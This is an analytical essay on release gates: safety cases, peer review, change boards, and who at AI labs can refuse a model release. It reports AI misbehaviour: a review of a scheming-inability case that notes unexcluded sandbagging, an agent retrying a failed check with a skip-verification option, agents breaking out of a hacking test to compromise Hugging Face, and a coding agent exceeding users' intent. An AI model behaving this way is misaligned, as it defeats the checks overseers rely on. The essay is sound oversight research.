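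Habli and colleagues also argue that researchers should ask whether the effort spent on a safety case would do more good elsewhere, such as in extra testing or in following detailed standards, rather than the usual question of whether the safety case has any effect. It almost certainly has some, if only because it takes money and time from other safety work. For Nimrod, a few days spent inspecting the compartment around the duct might have achieved more than four years of paperwork.

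A safety case can also do harm by making people feel that someone has dealt with the danger. The safety researchers Rob Alexander and Andrew Rae use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that gives people unwarranted assurance. They drew the idea from past accidents, which can show how safety work fails but not how often. Nimrod fits the description well, since the people who signed the case became more confident without learning anything about the duct.

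### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument in two steps. First, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both a basic understanding of its own circumstances (situational awareness) and the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans. Second, Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance on test tasks showed that it lacked at least one of these.

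Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end. METR has worked much more closely with Anthropic when reviewing Anthropic's reports.

The team used Assurance 2.0, a method that aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Robin Bloomfield, who helped create the method, also co-wrote the review. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid groupthink. The team then checked the definitions and logic, worked out its own routes by which a model could cause severe harm, and weighed the evidence by asking whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Finally,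 the reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case fails. The idea of trying to show that the system was unsafe came from Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases.

Many of their objections concerned terms that DeepMind had not defined.

| Term in the case | What the reviewers could not tell | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | How much damage counts | Nobody can judge whether the evidence is strong enough |
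| AI model | Whether this includes tools, long-term memory and scaffolding | Each can give a model new abilities |
| Internal deployment | Whether this means Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | Google runs Search, Android and Chrome, which a model could damage |
| Near future | When the case stops applying | Later models may have the missing abilities |

The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves before they could continue. They defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

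The reviewers also disputed the first step of the argument. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so a model would need similar stealth to cause it. The reviewers found no worked examples or detailed threat analysis supporting this. They cited the Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures. In each, one faulty software change did enormous damage without any stealth. Those were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur would have escaped notice. But they contradict the premise as DeepMind worded it, and a harmful change that looks like an honest mistake may need much less skill to hide.

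On the second step, the reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, and tests of a model's behaviour could not alone provide enough assurance for such a serious decision. DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself, but had not estimated the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable.

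The reviewers also found the main claim clear and the tests thoughtful, and commended DeepMind for releasing the tests publicly. Compared with most published justifications for releasing advanced models, they wrote, the case was "unusually explicit" about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of its own weaknesses. The reviewers attributed the gaps to the immaturity of the field and not to DeepMind in particular. They could make most of their criticisms only because DeepMind had been so open, which matters when comparing it with developers that publish less.

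The reviewers could not determine whether the safety case had informed any deployment decision or was only research. DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a document describing the released model, which suggests that it mattered to the release. But in its later safety framework, the company described its approach to this kind of risk as exploratory. The reviewers brainstormed 14 possible purposes for the case, from supporting a release to heading off regulation.

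The review judged DeepMind's safety case by the standards for one that supports a real deployment, but it is unclear whether DeepMind used it to decide on deployment. The missing details are serious if it did, though many are forgivable if DeepMind meant only to propose a method. The review came out in April 2026, nearly a year after the case, so it could not have influenced the original decision.

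How much Assurance 2.0 contributed is also uncertain. The reviewers' first individual readings had already raised many of the doubts they developed later, and the team members who formally weighed the evidence found the exercise instructive but its results "not directly useful". With closer contact with the developer, the team could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. Instead, it spent much of its time building the descriptions and risk analysis it would have expected the developer to provide. An approver with authority to refuse could have sent the case back after the first reading, which is a much easier way to improve it.

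### What makes a self-written case informative

A safety case is useful evidence to an approver only if it would have been noticeably harder to write for an unsafe system. The author can help by stating in advance what would make the case fail. DeepMind could have named the test scores, new tools or changes in oversight that would invalidate its argument. BAE and the project team could have agreed that no case was complete while a hazard capable of destroying the aircraft remained open. The duct fire hazard would then have blocked the signatures in 2004, regardless of what anyone believed about 30 years of safe flying.

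The author's conditions will still reflect what the author thought of, so other people need to write the counter-arguments. At least two reviewers should read the case separately before they compare notes, because reviewers' findings overlapped so little in Greenwell's study. They also need enough time before the decision, and the author should publish the reviewers' objections with the answers. An objection the author cannot answer should stay in the case as an open risk, with the name of the person who accepted it.

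An expiry date matters especially for AI, because the case depends on the model lacking abilities that developers are working to add. Planning and understanding other people's beliefs make a model more useful but also help it deceive. Since a model can gain new tools or many more users within weeks, the case should also lapse when such a change occurs, just as the ruptured duct in 2004 should have reopened the Nimrod's hazard list.

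A safety case should name the decision it supports, who will make it, and what they will do if the argument fails. Reviewers can then judge how strong the evidence must be, since a trial with 50 engineers needs less than a release across Google. Outsiders can also check later whether the case was part of a binding gate. A developer that never names a decision can present the same document as a safety justification if the reviews are good and as exploratory research if they are not.

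## Peer review and change boards in software release

Few software changes come with a safety case. A company that releases software several times a day needs approval within hours, so it usually relies on a colleague of the person who wrote the change, a change advisory board outside the team, or both. Companies make so many changes that researchers can measure how often approved changes fail, which they can rarely do for aircraft or AI models.

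### What each approver can see

Peer review usually takes place in a tool that records every step. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) describes one such tool, Gerrit. The author uploads a proposed change, reviewers comment on it, and the author answers the comments or uploads a better version. Reviewers also score the change to show whether they agree with it and how confident they are, while "verifiers", who can be people or automated tests, check that it works. A team might require a positive score from one reviewer and one verifier. Once a change has both, Gerrit automatically adds it to the shared code.

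Some teams let the review tool pick reviewers who know the code being changed, or ask for volunteers on a mailing list. On other teams, the code's author invites the reviewers, so an author in a hurry can choose someone lenient.

A colleague reads the code and often knows the program around it, so they can notice a wrong formula or a forgotten case. They are less likely to know what other teams plan to release the same night. They may also focus on what is easiest to criticise. McIntosh and colleagues cite complaints from Microsoft developers that reviewers often focus on minor logic errors and neglect deeper design problems.

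Members of a change advisory board typically come from operations, security and the business side. They seldom read the code, and instead review a summary of the change, its risk rating, the test results and a plan for undoing it. They can notice that two teams plan to change the same database on the same evening, or that a bank wants to replace its payment software on payday. But the person who made the change usually writes the summary, so the board has little chance of finding a fault that person missed.

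An approver can stop a bad change only by noticing the fault and then refusing to approve it. Suppose a colleague of the author notices 60% of serious faults but insists on a fix in only 70% of those cases, because they share the author's deadline. That colleague stops 42% of bad changes. A board that notices 20% and refuses 95% of the time stops 19%. The board's distance from the team makes refusing easier, but it stops fewer bad changes because it notices fewer faults.

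### DORA's survey

The best-known evidence against distant approvers is in DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*. DORA had collected over 31,000 survey responses in six years, almost 1,000 of them in 2019. Respondents described their own organisations, which DORA sorted into four performance levels based on how often they released software, how long a finished change took to reach users, how often changes failed, and how quickly they restored service afterwards.

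Respondents to DORA's survey who needed a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was linked to fewer failed changes. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, so some of the trouble may come from confusing procedures rather than from outside approval itself.

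The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against formal approval than it seems. Only 12% of respondents were in the lowest group, so most organisations with formal approval must have been outside it. The ranking also depends on speed. Low performers took one to six months to get a finished change to users, so a board that meets monthly can push an organisation towards that group even if it makes every release safer.

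The finding about failed changes matters more for safety, but DORA measured failure coarsely. The survey offered six bands for the failure rate, and the median answer for three of the four groups was in the lowest, 0% to 15%. If a change board cut an organisation's failure rate from 12% to 2%, the respondent would still give the same answer.

A survey taken at one moment also cannot show whether the board or the failures came first. DORA observes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals. If they do, organisations with unreliable software will tend to have more boards, even if the boards help. DORA's statistical model accounted for industry and company size, but it was based on correlations and could not rule this out.

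DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and its own contacts, and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that this probably limited the sample to organisations already familiar with the methods it studies. The stated margin of error of 3% would be right for a random sample, but this sample was not random. DORA is also part of Google Cloud, which sells services for the fast, automated releases that DORA recommends.

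DORA also describes its earlier evidence confusingly. It writes that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates" in 2014, which literally means that such approval went with fewer failures. But it then cites the same 2014 report as consistent with finding no such benefit. The rest of the discussion suggests that the wording is a mistake.

Even with these limits, the survey casts doubt on the assumption that boards work. If boards prevented failures on a large scale, for example by halving a rate of 40%, the effect should have shown up in the answers. The survey does not establish that colleagues catch more bad changes than boards do, but an organisation that moves approval further from the team needs some other reason to believe the new approver is better.

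### A million changes at British financial firms

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reported in February 2021 that failed technology changes caused a quarter of the high-severity incidents that harmed consumers and the market. The FCA had analysed records of more than a million changes that a sample of firms made in 2019, along with questionnaires and workshops. Records of individual changes are better evidence than respondents' estimates of how often changes fail.

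About 1.6% of changes caused an incident, according to *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Of the 13,767 incidents, 14% affected customers. The rate for major changes was 3.8%, and they caused about 2,600 incidents, almost a fifth of the total. Those figures imply roughly 68,000 major changes. Participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller ones.

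*FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that change boards approved over 90% of the major changes the FCA reviewed, and that at some firms the board had not rejected a single one. The FCA questioned whether such boards were effective. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, describes a tendency to "rubber-stamp" changes and adds that most respondents were confident in their ability to assess risks, but probably rated themselves too highly.

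The FCA also had a kinder explanation, that boards may act as "flight control" rather than as a check on quality (Simmons & Simmons, *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, 2021). An air traffic controller who lets nearly every aircraft land is doing the job properly, because the job is to keep aircraft apart. Firms told the FCA that the main risk in their high-risk projects was dependence on other projects, which a board is well placed to manage. The danger is that everyone else may think the board has checked whether the change is safe.

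The approval rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Suppose firms propose 1,000 major changes, 38 of which would cause an incident, and a board approves 95% of the 1,000. A board that rejected 50 at random would stop about two of the 38, while a board that recognised every bad change would stop all 38 and might also reject 12 harmless ones out of caution.

The incident rate after approval is more informative. It would be 3.8% with the random board and zero with the one that recognises every bad change. If most of the major changes in the FCA's sample went through a board, the boards clearly missed a good many bad ones, but we still don't know how many they stopped. For example, a board might approve 950 changes, of which 36 cause incidents, and reject 50. It would have missed 95% of the bad changes if two of the rejected ones were bad, but only 42% if all 50 were. The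 firm cannot tell how many were bad because it never released them. The votes also leave out any weak proposals that teams repaired or withdrew before the meeting.

The review's other findings support good management but provide little evidence about boards. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents per change, as did firms that released often with automated tools. Emergency changes, which often skip the usual approval, caused incidents slightly less often than average, at 1.5%. The FCA suspected that people take more care with them. None of these comparisons shows what would happen if a particular firm abolished its board, because the firms and changes differed in many other ways.

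### Planting known faults

An organisation can measure an approver more directly by submitting changes it already knows are bad. Someone outside the approval process takes faults from past incidents, puts them into realistic proposals, and mixes these with ordinary work. The approvers may know the organisation runs such tests, but not which proposals are fake. The release system must block the fake changes whatever the approvers decide, so that a missed fault does no damage.

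Suppose a board catches 12 of 20 planted faults. Its estimated catch rate is 60%, which means an estimated false pass rate of 40%. With so few faults, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is wide, from about 36% to 81%. Another board that caught 16 of 20 would have an interval of about 56% to 94%, so the organisation could not confidently say which board was better. If the first board caught 60 of 100, its interval would shrink to about 50% to 70%.

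A board that meets weekly may take most of a year to see 20 fake proposals among its real ones. Peer reviewers see far more changes, so an organisation can test them much faster. Even 20 fake proposals are enough to expose a ritual gate, because a board that caught none of them would have a catch rate of at most about 17%.

The organisation also has to count how many sound changes the approvers reject, because a board that rejected everything would catch all 20 faults. The choice of faults matters too, because a board might catch every clash between two teams but miss every coding error, while a colleague might do the opposite. Sending the same faults to both would show whether the organisation needs both approvers, and for which kinds of change.

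Neither DORA nor the FCA ran a test like this. The main difficulty is probably that a manager who commissions one may learn that an expensive committee catches very little, and will then have to act on that finding.

### Careful review and later defects

Researchers who cannot plant faults have instead asked whether carefully reviewed code has fewer defects. McIntosh and colleagues studied three open-source projects, including Qt, a toolkit for building applications. They treated each folder of code as a component and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after a release.

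The share of a component's changes that were reviewed did not reliably predict whether it would have defects after release. In Qt 5.0, 18% of fully reviewed components had such defects, compared with 23% of the rest. In Qt 5.1 the gap was much larger, at 11% and 35%. The share of reviewed changes significantly improved the statistical model in only two of the four releases studied.

McIntosh and colleagues then looked for signs of superficial review in components where every change had been reviewed. They counted changes that only the author had approved, changes that nobody had discussed, and changes that reviewers had approved faster than 200 lines an hour. Lack of discussion was associated with more defects in all three releases they could analyse. Self-approval was linked to more defects in Qt 5.0 but not in 5.1, and the reverse was true of hasty approval. They estimated that a typical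 Qt 5.0 component would have up to five additional defects if authors alone had approved at least 84% of its changes, though this figure is a little high because they rounded fractions of a defect up.

The link between code review and defects looked weaker in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020), which reanalysed the Qt data and added Google's Chrome browser, whose developers must have every change reviewed. Adding the review measures to their model raised the share of variation in defects it explained from 61% to 62% for Qt 5.0 and from 64% to 66% for Qt 5.1. A component's earlier defects, its size and the number of people who had worked on it predicted defects much better. Krutauz and colleagues discussed the results with McIntosh, who did not think review measures were likely to explain more than these traditional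 ones.

The study also mapped how the measures related to one another and found no direct link between review and later defects. Components with many self-approved changes also had more undiscussed changes and more earlier defects. Superficial review may therefore be a symptom of a neglected or difficult part of the program rather than the cause of its defects.

These studies show that a reviewer's recorded approval is weak evidence that the code is sound, even when the reviewer is close enough to the code to understand it. They do not show that peer review is useless. Poor review may have caused some of a component's earlier defects, in which case adjusting for those defects hides part of review's effect. Reviewers had also looked at nearly all the code in Qt and Chrome, so the studies could compare better and worse reviews but could not measure what would happen without review.

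### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

Approvers can also examine the right change and still miss a failure that happens outside what they review. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician had failed to copy new trading software onto one of eight servers. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on an abandoned function, and the eighth server still contained that function. When orders arrived, the old function kept buying and selling because it no longer registered how many shares it had already traded.

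A colleague reading the new code might have objected to reusing the switch, but neither that colleague nor a board approving the plan could have seen that one server lacked the code. Knight needed a person or an automatic comparison to check that all eight servers were the same. No second technician reviewed the installation, and the firm had no written procedure requiring a second review.

Knight had some of the right precautions, but only in form. It installed the software in stages over several days, but customers could not use the new feature until 1 August, so the earlier stages revealed nothing. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old function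 on those servers too. The FCA's workshop participants stressed well-tested plans for undoing a change, and Knight's experience is a good reason to test such plans.

On 19 July 2024, the computer security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update despite having automated checks. The update, a data file that told CrowdStrike's software which suspicious behaviour to look for, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the new file made the software examine a 21st input when it had received only 20, so it tried to read memory it should not have. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the mismatch had not caused crashes before.

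The tool that validated these files passed the new one because it also assumed there would be 21 inputs. The check and the software shared an error, as two approvers with the same training can. CrowdStrike relied on the validator, a March test of this type of file, and the success of earlier files. Loading the new file on one ordinary Windows computer would very probably have exposed the fault.

CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its main program, but it sent data files like this one to everyone at once. It had evidently classed them as routine data that did not need the precautions it took with code, although they could also crash a computer. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped there. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that did not help computers that could no longer start,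 and technicians had to repair many by hand. The company has since introduced staged releases for these files.

### Reviewing what AI writes

AI has made code much faster to write, but someone still has to check it. According to Google Cloud, 90% of the people in DORA's 2025 survey used AI at work. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports that three in ten had little or no trust in the code it generated. In *Balancing AI tensions*, a qualitative study of software engineers, Baolin and Harvey found that the time developers save by writing with AI often goes into auditing and verifying the results.

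Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the survey's main finding as faster delivery, often with less stability. Google Cloud attributes the instability to a larger volume of changes in teams that lack strong automated tests and fast feedback. This survey evidence has many of the same limits as the 2019 report, but simple arithmetic suggests the same problem. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour for two hours a day can read 400 lines. If AI triples what their colleagues write, from 400 lines a day to 1,200, the reviewer must spend six hours, read three times as fast, or leave two-thirds of the code unread.

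Coding agents, which run commands as well as write code, add another kind of approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, traditionally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97% by August 2026. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who see the same question dozens of times a day stop reading it.

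As with the FCA's boards, the approval rate does not prove that. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user might also approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they are willing to refuse. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and a command to list the files in a folder gives them no such reason.

Anthropic used a planted-fault test to measure how often people refuse dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured, and approving the prompt did no harm. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused. "Auto mode", an automated check that uses an AI model to decide which commands may run, blocked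 89% of the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human review added very little to auto mode's automated check. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch as well.

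As testers tired, they refused fewer dangerous commands, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even the early figure is very low, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. Many testers may never have read the prompts closely, or may not have understood the commands.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it sells Claude Code and benefits when it runs longer without interruption. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may take more care when their own files are at risk. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. A gap of 75 percentage points is too large for these factors to reverse easily. However, the test measured quick decisions about single commands, so it does not show that colleagues reviewing a finished change catch only one fault in seven.

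Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and an AI model graded the harm.

Auto mode did less well on real mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 cases where Claude Code had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, the check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Some cases were collected only because an employee had refused permission, so the set includes dangers that people did notice. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed change as consent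 to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic gives the check the user's requests and the agent's commands but removes the agent's explanations, so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the check did worse. A similar approach would be useful in other gates. Safety cases and change proposals usually give the approver the argument first, but a reviewer could look at the change before reading the author's reasons for thinking it safe.

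Anthropic also let an outside group, Apollo Research, insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the check against them. Apollo then tested the strengthened check on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The second set had to be secret because a developer who knows the test attacks can prepare for them without making the gate any better against others.

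### Checks that bind without an approver

Some gates don't need a person to approve each change. The simplest is an automated test that runs on every proposed change and keeps it out of the product if it fails. Unlike a human reviewer, the test isn't affected by fatigue after 50 changes or by concern about a colleague's deadline. DORA gives the example of a limit on computing costs that blocks any change that would exceed it, even if a colleague has approved the change.

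A test is no longer a reliable check if the developer whose code it tests can change it. If the code fails, the developer could delete the test, loosen the expected answer or mark the test to be skipped, and the system would then report a pass. Anthropic describes an AI agent that did something similar when a check failed during a software release. It tried again with an option that skips verification.

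To prevent this, an organisation can give the tests that guard a release a different owner from the code. The code's author may still propose a better test, but the test's owner decides whether to accept it, and the current change must still pass the existing test. The settings that determine which tests run need the same protection. Claude Code's auto mode applies this principle to its users. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written standing permissions for commands, and most of those permissions were broad enough to let almost anything through. Auto mode ignores the broad ones while it is on.

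Tests can only look for problems that someone has thought of, so organisations also use staged rollouts. Suppose a program crashes once in every 1,000 sessions, and a new version doubles that rate. In a first stage of 10,000 sessions, the old version would crash about 10 times and the new one about 20. Stopping the rollout at 20 crashes would halt a sound version less than 1% of the time, but would catch the faulty one only about half the time. With 50,000 sessions and a limit of 75 crashes, the team would catch the faulty version more than 99% of the time and almost never stop a sound one.

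A release stage that is too small or too short to reveal faults is only a formality, as Knight's was. The first stage also has to include the kinds of customers and equipment that might have trouble. A fault that affects only old computers will not show up on employees' new laptops.

In an automatic rollback, the system restores the previous version as soon as crashes reach a set limit. Nobody has to admit a mistake or wake a manager, and a team that wants to continue must argue for an exception instead of waiting to see what happens. This only works as a gate if someone outside the team sets the limit before the rollout starts and the team can't raise it partway through. The organisation also has to practise the rollback, because restoring an old version can itself cause damage.

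Checks during a staged release work best when harm appears quickly, the system can measure it, and restoring the old version repairs it. A fault that corrupts a few records a day may pass every stage. Rollback cannot cancel completed trades, restart a computer that no longer responds, or retrieve leaked private data. Changes that could do this kind of harm have to be blocked before the first stage. An automated test can block them only if someone has foreseen the fault; otherwise, a person with the authority to refuse the release has to do it.

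## Who can refuse a release

At the leading AI developers, the authority to refuse a release usually belongs to the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue and keeping up with competitors. Safety staff test the models and give advice, but most cannot stop a release on their own.

### Recommending, deciding and overruling

OpenAI's row in the table comes from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, whose thresholds the company was still applying in September 2026. Anthropic's row comes from its July 2026 policy, and Google DeepMind's from its 2025 framework.

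| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | The board |
| Anthropic | Internal experts who draft the risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust, if the case leans heavily on competitors' models |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | Internal councils of Google DeepMind and Google | Not specified |

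OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for a year at a time and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". Otherwise, the group could block a release without explaining why by never finishing its review. That justifies part of the rule, but a deadline would solve the same problem while restricting the group much less.

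Only the board can reverse the leadership's decision. Its Safety and Security Committee may demand reports and review decisions, but it does not have to approve each release. According to the Obsolete newsletter article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was no longer on the committee and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. This was an improvement, because Altman had been helping to supervise his own decisions. Still, a committee that reviews a release afterwards can have the model withdrawn but cannot undo any harm the model has already done.

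OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, refers to the same decision procedure. It also commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. A chief executive could therefore release a model against the group's advice only by judging the risk to be lower than the group did. Outsiders would struggle to tell such an override from an honest disagreement about the evidence.

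If both of Anthropic's approvers must agree, the Responsible Scaling Officer can hold up a release by withholding approval, which nobody on OpenAI's advisory group can do. But the officer still works for the company. Google DeepMind's councils spread the decision over several people, so one executive can't easily force a release, but outsiders have no named person to hold responsible.

### Approvals that did not exist

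In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models before release. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman told OpenAI's directors the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Hagey reported that the independent directors learned of the test from an employee.

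Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a deposition shown in court in May 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her a new model did not need the safety board's review. She sent it through the review anyway.

Toner said publicly that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, replied in 2024 that a law firm had reviewed the events of November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman, and had concluded that the directors did not act out of concern about product safety or security. That conclusion is about the directors' motives and doesn't settle whether two of the enhancements lacked approval.

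In India nobody waited for the safety board's answer, in the first episode the directors heard the wrong answer, and in Murati's case the model nearly missed the review. None of these accounts describes the safety board refusing a model and Altman overruling it. The authority to refuse a model has no effect if nobody submits the model for review. The errors came to light because Toner asked for documents, an employee spoke up, and Murati did not rely on what Altman had told her.

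OpenAI's current framework would make such errors easier to catch. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, so Altman could not settle a question like Murati's by himself. The company must document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. But the leadership may decide without the group, so it could openly skip the review and still follow the framework.

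The power of OpenAI's own directors also proved hard to use. When they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Most of the company's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The present directors can reverse a release, but they know how the last board's confrontation with the chief executive ended.

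### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

In summer 2026, two separate events led OpenAI to pause some of its training and delay a model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of hacking ability and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then evaluations of Astra, which was not involved in the breach, suggested that it might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

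| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | Agents breach Hugging Face, and OpenAI afterwards pauses some of its most advanced training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out "Critical" abilities in Astra, and pauses Astra work that does not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | The largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
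| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |

The two-week pause was therefore a response to the breach, and the largest run had already restarted when OpenAI rated Astra. OpenAI did respond to the suspicion that Astra was "Critical". Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced tighter controls on the model and monitoring of everything it did as an agent.

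A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for Astra's rating. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also took over a computer by having a hardened browser open a file, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

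OpenAI justified releasing Astra anyway partly by pointing to its better behaviour. In tests with disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts at getting help from Astra would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitored users and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

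OpenAI also set traps modelled on the Hugging Face breach to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, though even no attacks in 100 tests would be compatible with a true attack rate of about 3%.

OpenAI's three posts about the episode don't name the person who decided or mention the Safety Advisory Group. Under the framework, the decision was up to Altman or someone he had designated, after advice from the group. Outsiders cannot tell whether the group asked for more time or less.

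Whether OpenAI followed its framework is debatable. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a "Critical" model until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. OpenAI had not specified them when it published the framework in 2025, and expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In August 2026, it halted some of the work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) said the company would revise the framework, but did not include the revision.

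OpenAI's governance framework says the company has treated earlier models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Had it done the same with Astra, the halt would have begun on 7 August and covered all further development. OpenAI could argue that Astra was not yet officially "Critical" in August, and that by September it had described the safeguards the framework called for. But the rule is easy for OpenAI to satisfy, because it writes the standard for resuming development and judges whether it has met that standard.

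Even so, the gate was binding. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and released the model with restrictions and monitoring that inconvenienced legitimate customers. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to hurry. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw sales of AI for cyberdefence as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. But it had also just had a public failure involving these same abilities, and the US government was watching. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. It would have been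 awkward to release the model a week later without new safeguards.

### The model OpenAI shelved

The next refusal was clearer. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was meant to replace GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation the same day, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

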